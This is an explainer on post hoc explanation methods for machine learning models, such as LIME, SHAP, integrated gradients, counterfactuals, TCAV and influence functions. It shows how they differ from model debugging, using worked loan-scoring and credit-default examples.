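# Post hoc explanation of AI models and its relation to model debugging

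## What is a post hoc explanation?

A post hoc explanation is an account of how a trained AI model behaves, obtained after training either by applying a separate method to the model or by asking the model itself. It can be a list of the facts that counted most against a loan applicant, a heat map laid over an X-ray image, or a paragraph in which a chatbot gives reasons for its answer. Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) build such explanations mainly for models that are too large for a person to follow directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives two main reasons for wanting to understand a model: people use it to make high-stakes decisions, or they need to troubleshoot it. Troubleshooting, or model debugging, means finding and fixing what is wrong with a model. Whether a post hoc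 explanation suits that work depends largely on what kind of thing it is.

### A model that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' income, debts, missed payments and account age, along with whether they repaid. The first four are features, the inputs to the model. The model is a formula that turns an applicant's features into an output, a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment. The formula contains numbers called parameters or weights. Training is an automatic procedure that compares the formula's outputs with what past borrowers did and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the errors are small. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the bank uses the formula to score new applicants.

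In the simplest version, the formula multiplies each feature by one weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt + b₃ × missed payments

Statisticians call this logistic regression. A loan officer could calculate the score with a pocket calculator and see from the sign and size of b₂ how debt affects it. Real lenders use such models. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

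The bank might instead train a neural network, which passes the features through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The network may have millions of weights, and the bank can print out every one. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) concede that a network is open to inspection in this sense, but they consider the printout useless as an explanation for anything beyond trivial problems. The effect of debt, for example, depends on thousands of weights, and its size changes with the applicant's other features.

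Lipton proposes a strict test of transparency, in which a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. For a network with a million weights, this would take more than eleven days of nonstop work for a single applicant, at one multiplication a second. The person would have reproduced the computer's score but would still have no usable reason for it.

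People call such a model a black box. Rudin also uses the term for secret models, however simple. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will commit another offence. She thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand COMPAS well enough if its owner published it.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

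An interpretable model is designed so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. For the bank, it could be a short decision tree that refuses a loan if the applicant missed more than two payments last year or has debts exceeding half of yearly income, and otherwise approves it. Rudin gives a real example from criminal justice, a model with three rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the whole model, so it needs no separate explanation. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

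The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in the data. CORELS searches through possible rule lists for the one with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Readability is thus a constraint on the training itself.

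*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) contrasts interpretable models, which come from a restricted set of functions that people can comprehend, with post hoc explanation, which lets training choose from an unrestricted set and then derives a separate explanation of the resulting model. The bank trains the network that predicts best and afterwards applies an explanation method, such as one that scores how much each feature contributed to a refusal. Lipton considers it an advantage that this doesn't reduce predictive performance.

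Rudin's central objection to post hoc explanations is that they cannot match the model everywhere. If an explanation did, it would be equivalent to the model, and the bank could use it in place of the network. So the explanation must be wrong for some applicants (one in ten, if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and the bank usually won't know which ones. For high-stakes decisions, she advises using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

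How widely that advice applies depends on whether interpretable models predict as well as opaque ones. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe a tension between accuracy and explainability, since the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms on the same fixed data differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret the results and clean up the data brought significant gains. Her case is strong for data such as a table of loan applicants, but much weaker for a chatbot. Nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design, and for such models, according to *Position* (2026), post hoc methods are often the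 only tools available.

A readable form also doesn't guarantee a readable model. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. In an example from Sheh and Monteath, the right policy is to refuse whenever debt exceeds savings, which a person grasps at once. An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate this policy with a staircase of if-then rules. If the staircase is long, a reader learns about as much from it as from the weights of a network.

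### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants a local explanation, such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified." A manager deciding whether to use the model wants a global one, such as "People who are behind on their current credit get lower scores."

The difference hardly matters for logistic regression, because an extra thousand dollars of debt shifts the weighted sum z by the same amount for every applicant. In a neural network, debt may matter a lot for people on low incomes and barely at all for others, so a correct explanation of one refusal can be wrong for another. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes local approximations as accurate for only a "slice" of the model. That slice can be very thin for images. Lipton warns that changing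 a single pixel may produce a quite different map of which regions matter.

Local explanations are a poor basis for predicting what a model will do next. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review prepared for the US military's research agency, notes that users mostly want to understand how a system will behave in future but usually receive a justification of what it has just done.

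### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they criticize many researchers for conflating the two.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model fine-tuned on old medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. When asked to explain a prediction, the model generates a text about white blood cell counts and serotonin levels. The doctor finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, which actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit or on the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is unfaithful, but because it is plausible, the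 doctor does not look further.

In other cases, an unfaithful explanation can be more useful than a faithful one. Suppose a pupil asks a language model for the value of 5! (five factorial) and gets 120. If the model had memorised the answer, the faithful explanation would be that it did, and the pupil would learn nothing from it. The textbook line 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would help the pupil, whether or not the model computed the answer that way. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that which property matters more depends on the use. Someone looking for a fault in the model needs a faithful explanation, as the doctor does.

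An explanation can be unfaithful even when it reproduces the model's outputs. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. In the American data both features correlate with race, so a simple rule based on race could imitate the model's predictions fairly well. Anyone who took the rule for an explanation would wrongly believe that the model used race. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula containing race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

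Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that readers who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on.

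Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and over which range of inputs. That question is sensible, but six years later there is still no agreed way to answer it. Researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

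### Bugs and spurious signals

A bug in a trained model is a defect in the data, the model or its inputs that causes wrong outputs or wrong learned associations. The weekday in the epilepsy example is a spurious signal, a common source of bugs. A spurious signal is something in the training data that predicts the label (the recorded answer the model is trained to reproduce) but has no real connection with it.

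The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cars by the highway in the background. It can score very well on test photographs from the same collection but fail on a car parked on grass. Rudin, a firm critic of post hoc explanation, cites a real case in which a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient's condition. She grants that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

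### How explainable AI became a field

In the 1970s, programmers wrote expert systems as explicit rules, and a program such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, could display the chain of rules behind a diagnosis. According to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), MYCIN's developers added this feature because doctors would not accept its diagnoses without seeing the reasoning. The paper's own system let players of a US Army training game click on a simulated soldier after a mission and ask about the platoon's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to that paper. Models that learned from data then displaced hand-written rules, and their outputs were harder to explain. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) dates the formal research field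 to 2016, when DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI and the European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR. Many lawyers and researchers read the GDPR as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

DARPA wanted to help the user of a system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a recommendation, while the European law concerns the person affected by a decision. Developers are a third audience, and perhaps the main one in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that companies often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. These audiences differ in what they already know and what they want. A sentence about debt may be all that a refused applicant can use, but it would give an engineer little help in finding out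 why the network gives the wrong score to a whole group of borrowers.

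## How do the main methods produce an explanation?

Researchers have developed separate explanation methods for different questions about a model, so two methods can give different numbers for the same decision without either being wrong.

A formula small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. Suppose a bank scores its applicants with

f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂

where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, both in units of $50,000, and lends to anyone who scores at least 2.5. Because of the second term, savings raise the score only for people who have an income. Anna has one unit of each and scores 3. Ben has the same income but no savings, so he scores 2 and the bank refuses him. Nobody needs a post hoc explanation of such a short formula, but it lets a reader check each method's answer against the model itself.

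### Local surrogate models (LIME)

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one for inputs close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the best-known way to build one, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It has four steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of pieces that are either present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
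2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing randomly chosen pieces, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, for example exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ, called the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the copies by minimising the sum of weight × (model's output − surrogate's output)², and allow it only a handful of pieces.

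In LIME, the coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

For Anna, treat income and savings as the two pieces and let "absent" mean zero. Only four copies are possible: Anna as she is (score 3), without savings (2), without income (0) and without either (0). Choose σ so that removing one piece cuts the weight to 1/4 and removing both cuts it to 1/16. If the four copies turn up equally often, the best-fitting surrogate is

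−0.64 + 2.8 × (income present) + 0.8 × (savings present)

so income gets 2.8 and savings get 0.8. A very large σ, which gives all copies about the same weight, would change these scores to 2.5 and 0.5. A very small one would bring them close to 3 and 1, the points Anna would lose if she lost only her income or only her savings. Nothing in the bank's formula determines which width is right.

LIME needs no access to the model's weights, only the ability to run the model many times on altered copies of the input. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares methods at the default settings of standard software, uses 5,000 copies per explanation and reports the ten highest-scoring features. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, but they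 needed about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network.

The user also decides what counts as a piece, which limits what the explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of image patches can explain that label, because the tint is in all of them.

Because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run can produce different scores for the same decision. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) reviews several successors that try to reduce this variation and presents its own, EAGLE. EAGLE starts with a small set of copies, then adds those that should most improve the estimates of the surrogate's coefficients, favoring copies close to the original. It also reports how uncertain each score is, which LIME does not.

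### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted to replace LIME's rule-of-thumb weights with ones that follow from stated principles. They used the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members. In their method, the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for a given input and a base value, the output when no feature is known. They called the resulting scores SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations.

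Calculating them means adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the change in output when it joins. The credit can depend on the order, so it is averaged over all orders. In Anna's example, an unknown feature counts as zero. If income joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and savings then add 1. If savings join first, they add nothing, and income then adds 3. Income therefore gets (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and savings get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

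For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S runs over every subset of F that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, it is always 1/2.

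Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that consist of a base value plus one score per feature, a class that includes LIME's linear surrogates. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties together:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

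The LIME surrogate for Anna lacks local accuracy, since −0.64 + 2.8 + 0.8 is 2.96 and her score is 3.

The proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), and most models cannot run with a feature missing. In the original definition, v(S) is the average output over people who share the known values. To find Anna's score with savings unknown, the bank would average over the savings of people with her income. That average is hard to estimate, so software commonly treats the features as independent and averages over everyone in a background dataset. Averaging only over people who share the known values can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if it correlates with one the model does use. Averaging over everyone avoids this but runs the model on unlikely combinations, such as a student's income with a retired executive's savings.

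Cost is the other difficulty. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, and 20 features already have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, but gives a subset with s of the M features the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the output at both ends. In Anna's case it must give 0 with no features and 3 with both, so if income gets a, savings get 3 − a. The other two subsets have outputs of 2 and 0. Minimising (2 − a)² + (0 − (3 − a))² gives a = 2.5, the same as averaging over orders.

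Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs and some background data, but methods for particular kinds of model are faster. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the bank used logistic regression, debt's SHAP value for the weighted sum z would be b₂ × (this applicant's debt − average debt). *TRACE* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, calculates the values exactly and in reasonable time.

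### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put. For the bank's formula,

∂f/∂x₁ = 2 + x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁

which at Anna's position gives 3 for income and 1 for savings. These numbers add up to 4, more than her score. That isn't a mistake, because they are rates of change and not shares of a total.

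Neural networks are trained with gradients, so anyone who has the network can compute them quickly with the same software. The gradient method requires no baseline. For an image classifier, it gives one number per pixel, which researchers display as a heat map called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, a related method, uses the coarse maps of detected patterns in a late layer of an image network. It weights each map by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, adds the maps up, discards negative values and enlarges the result to cover the image. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to show where brain scans or photographs of the retina differ between two groups of people.

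A plain gradient can miss a feature that determined the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone accounts for the whole rise. A capped credit score would likewise have a zero gradient with respect to income for an applicant rich enough to reach the cap.

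Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts at a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The path from the baseline (0, 0) to Anna passes through the points (α, α), where α runs from 0 to 1. Along this path, the gradient for income is 2 + α, which averages 2.5, and the gradient for savings is α, which averages 0.5. These averages add up to 3, the difference between Anna's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and show that it holds in general.

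The software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With 50 equal steps, each using the gradient at its far end, Anna's values come out as 2.51 and 0.51, and their total of 3.02 is slightly off. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the total against the actual difference in output and adding steps if the two disagree. They found 20 to 300 steps enough for most networks, but used up to 1,000 for a translation system, where the method mostly traced the German "und" to the English "and", for example.

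The choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. There is no obvious equivalent for a loan applicant. Suppose the bank compares Anna with someone who has the same savings but no income, at (0, 1). That person also scores 0. The two differ only in income, so Shapley values and integrated gradients now both give 3 to income and 0 to savings.

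| Question about Anna's score | Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast would it change with a small change in each feature? | Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| How much of the gap to someone with no income and no savings is due to each feature? | Shapley values or integrated gradients | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| How much of the gap to someone with no income and equal savings is due to each feature? | Shapley values or integrated gradients | 3 | 0 |
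| Which linear formula best fits her score and the scores without one or both features, if closer copies count more? | LIME, with the weights above | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Each row is correct. If Anna's income rises by 0.01, her score rises by 0.03, as the gradient predicts. Savings should get no credit for a gap between two people with equal savings, but they should get some for a gap between Anna and a person with nothing. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

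Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in both comparisons, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, consider a model whose output is the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path from baseline to input, the first feature is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it the entire output of 1. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. The output stays at 0 until both are present, so whichever is added second gets the credit, and each feature receives 1/2 on average. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

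### Counterfactual explanations

Unlike these scores, a counterfactual explanation shows Ben how to get a loan by identifying what change to the input would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

Ben needs another half point. With savings of 0.5, his score would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the bank would lend. An income of 1.25 and no savings would also give 2.5. In money, he needs either $25,000 in savings or a yearly income of $62,500 instead of $50,000. He could also combine the two, since an income of 1.2 with savings of 0.1 gives 2.5.

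An attribution would have given Ben a different explanation. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 2 to his income and 0 to his savings. Savings contributed nothing to his score because he has none, but under the same formula, acquiring some would reverse the refusal.

For a model too complex to solve by hand, a computer has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the input x′ to minimise

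λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d measures the distance from the actual input x. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Starting the search from several random points yields several counterfactuals, which may suit different people. A search by trial and error needs only the model's outputs, while the optimiser in their experiments also uses gradients.

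The user must choose the distance measure, and this choice largely determines which explanation the person receives. In raw units, Ben's change in income (0.25) is smaller than his change in savings (0.5). Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation from the median, a measure of its typical spread in the data. If this deviation were 0.2 for income and 1 for savings, the distances would be 1.25 and 0.5, and the change in savings would become the smaller one.

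They demonstrate the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for an average prediction required a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have. With the scaled distance, the counterfactual left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. Early versions of the search also assigned students a race of −0.3 or 0.9, so the researchers restricted that variable to its only valid values, 0 and 1.

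For some black students in this dataset, the nearest counterfactual included being white. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's treatment of those students depended on race. The same network produced counterfactuals for white students that left race unchanged, so a feature can affect a network's output even when a counterfactual doesn't change it. A counterfactual explanation describes one way to get a different output and leaves out other things the output depends on.

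### Concept activation (TCAV)

A single pixel is harder for people to interpret than a feature such as a bank customer's income or savings. An engineer might want to know whether stripes influence how a network recognises zebras, but the network's input features are pixels, not stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for such questions.

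The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures for a concept. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that one chosen layer produces for each picture. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones by their activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

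Next comes a gradient, taken with respect to the layer's activations instead of the pixels. For a zebra photograph x with activations a(x), the sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations. A positive S means that a small push in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If that holds for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8. The explanation is thus global, since it describes a whole class of inputs. It ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a large effect and a tiny one count the same.

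Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. On two widely used image networks, the accepted concepts included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

TCAV requires access to the model's activations and gradients, but not retraining. The user chooses the layer, the concept and the pictures that represent it, and the resulting direction reflects whatever those pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. Later tools such as sparse autoencoders are meant to remove this restriction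 by finding directions without labelled examples.

### Training-point ranking (influence functions)

A model's output also depends on its training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for the training examples most responsible for a given output by estimating how the output would change if one example had been missing. The direct method is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for each of 55,000 training images would take 55,000 training runs.

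Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The influence of training example z on the loss at a test example t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients measure how the loss on each example changes with the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Deleting z changes the loss at t by roughly −I(z, t)/n, where n is the number of training examples.

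The approximation is easy to check on a model with one parameter θ, which predicts the same chance of repayment for everyone. Suppose its training data has four borrowers, three who repaid (1) and one who did not (0). With the loss ½(θ − y)², training sets θ to the average, 0.75. Without the defaulter, θ would be 1, an increase of 0.25. In the influence calculation, H equals 1 and the gradient for the defaulter is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, so the predicted increase is 0.75/4, or about 0.19. The estimate is too low because the formula treats a deletion as a very small change, but this one removes a quarter of the data. With 100 borrowers, the estimate would be 1% too low.

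Koh and Liang found that such estimates closely matched the results of retraining a logistic regression model that recognises handwritten digits. The theory assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks don't satisfy this assumption, but Koh and Liang still found the estimates informative for a small one.

The result is a scored list of training examples, some helpful and some harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language tasks, reverses the sign of the scores to make them easier to read. With this change, removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. A harmful example can be correctly labeled. Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7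 that makes the model less sure of the right answer for a test image of another 7, because the two look so different.

This family requires the most access, since it uses the parameters, the gradients and the training data. Inverting H directly is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters, so Koh and Liang approximate the effect of the inverse by repeated sampling. The user must choose how many samples to draw and which output and loss to explain.

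### Which methods people use

Feature attribution is the most common kind of explanation in practice. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms that used AI reported some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking of a model's features, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was the most common type of model, at 32% of all uses. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for such models, which probably explains part of SHAP's popularity in finance. Insurance supervisors have also endorsed these tools, with reservations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises international guidance under which an insurer might deploy a complex model only together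 with tools such as Shapley values or LIME.

In medicine, the choice of method depends on the type of data. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review of 36 studies, counted about 21 that used SHAP, 12 that used Grad-CAM and 11 that used LIME, with some studies using more than one. SHAP is by far the most common method for tables of patient data. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found it in 21 of the 22 studies that explained their models, with a marked rise in 2025. Grad-CAM is the most common method for scans. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found it or a close variant in 21 of 32 studies, and SHAP in two. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* found Grad-CAM or a close variant in 9 of its 19 studies from 2026.

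Counterfactual explanations are less widely used but established. *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes DiCE, a program that generates them, among five widely used methods, alongside SHAP, LIME and two global methods. The global methods are permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the people in the data and measures how much accuracy the model loses, and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one feature. TCAV and influence functions are not on that list or among the main methods in the healthcare review. Popularity is weak evidence of quality, however. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM in healthcare research to their popularity rather than to systematic comparison with the alternatives.

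## How does explaining a model differ from debugging it?

In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) argue that explaining a model directly increases understanding, while debugging it directly increases trust by testing the model and repairing the errors it finds. An explanation that people find acceptable usually raises their trust too, but Hall and colleagues regard this as a side effect. Explanation and debugging are easy to confuse because developers often use post hoc explanations to look for faults in a model, and researchers present both as ways to build trust.

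On this view, people can understand a model without trusting it, and vice versa. Hall and colleagues give an example of each.

### A credit model that is explainable but not trustworthy

The first example uses 2005 data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The data has 23 features, including credit limit, age, and six months of bills, payments and repayment status. Hall and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model to predict which customers would default on their next bill. The most important feature here is PAY_0, the repayment status in the latest month. A value of −1 means the customer paid on time, 2 means the customer was two months late, and so on.

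Shapley values for the whole model ranked PAY_0 as the most important feature. In a programming notebook on the same data, Hall (2020) calls it "Perhaps too important", but the ranking alone cannot show whether the model relies on it too much. *Residual analysis for model debugging* (Hall, 2019) reports that PAY_0 has the strongest correlation with default of all the features (0.32), so a good model should rely on it to some extent.

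Hall and colleagues looked at the residuals to find out whether the model relied on it too much. A residual is the actual outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted probability. If the model gives a customer a 5% chance of default and the customer defaults, the residual is 0.95. If it predicts 89% and the customer pays, the residual is −0.89. Hall and colleagues used the deviance residual, a variant that has the same sign but penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

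The model's errors varied with PAY_0. Customers with a value of 1 or less, whom Hall and colleagues count as paying on time, often had large positive residuals because they defaulted when the model predicted they would pay. Customers with higher values often had large negative residuals because they paid when the model predicted they would default. Hall and colleagues conclude that the model is explainable but probably not trustworthy.

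The notebook shows some of the customers behind these errors. A 37-year-old man who had paid on time in all six months defaulted, though the model put his chance of default at 5%. A 41-year-old woman was two months late in the latest two months and seven months late in each of the four before. The model put her chance of default at 89%, but she did not default. Her bill was only 150 Taiwan dollars a month, roughly five US dollars. Of the five worst false alarms that Hall lists, four involved customers whose monthly bills never exceeded 2,400 Taiwan dollars. The model apparently gave too little weight to the size of the overdue sum, a flaw that nobody could have found from the importance ranking.

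However, large residuals do not prove that a model is faulty. Suppose that 5% of customers with perfect records default for reasons that are not in the data, such as a sudden illness. A model that predicts 5% for all of them is right about the group but will have a large residual for each person who defaults. A second model that predicts better from the same data would be stronger evidence of a fault. Hall did something similar by adding a feature, the standard deviation of each customer's six monthly bills, as a possible sign of financial instability. Hall describes the retrained model as improved, which suggests that the original had missed something useful in the bills.

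The explanation succeeded in this case, even though it reduced trust in the model. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, not push them towards trusting it. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. A lender could easily justify predicting default for someone who is months behind, but the actual reason looks much worse when we know the debt was five dollars.

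### Trust without explanation

Conversely, banks trusted fraud detection models that performed well, although nobody understood them by today's standards. Banks were using neural networks for this years before reliable explanation methods were widely available, and Hall and colleagues cite a 1998 patent on the technique.

That trust rested on a track record, which is reasonable evidence as long as conditions stay the same. Fraudsters change their methods, so a bank that relies on a model's track record has to keep measuring the model's performance.

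### The debugging toolbox

The usual way to check a model is to measure its accuracy on test data, but this can miss many problems. The credit model in Hall's notebook scored 0.78 on AUC, a common measure, meaning it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 78% of the time. The score does not show which customers the model misjudged. O'Reilly's *Selecting and Debugging XGBoost Models* warns that such measures also provide little information about fairness, privacy, security or stability.

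*Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) describes four main ways to find problems that accuracy scores miss. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, where the tester makes up interesting inputs and looks at the outputs. In the bank's formula from the previous section, f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, x₁ is income and x₂ is savings in units of $50,000. A tester might try a retired applicant with no income and $2 million in savings. The score is 2 × 0 + 0 × 40 = 0, so the bank would refuse one of its safest applicants.

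Testers can also automate the search for such cases. On the Taiwanese data, a systematic search found customers whose predicted risk was unusually high because their two latest payments were low. Hall and Burt recommend starting with a "random attack", which feeds the model large amounts of random input to trigger software and mathematical errors.

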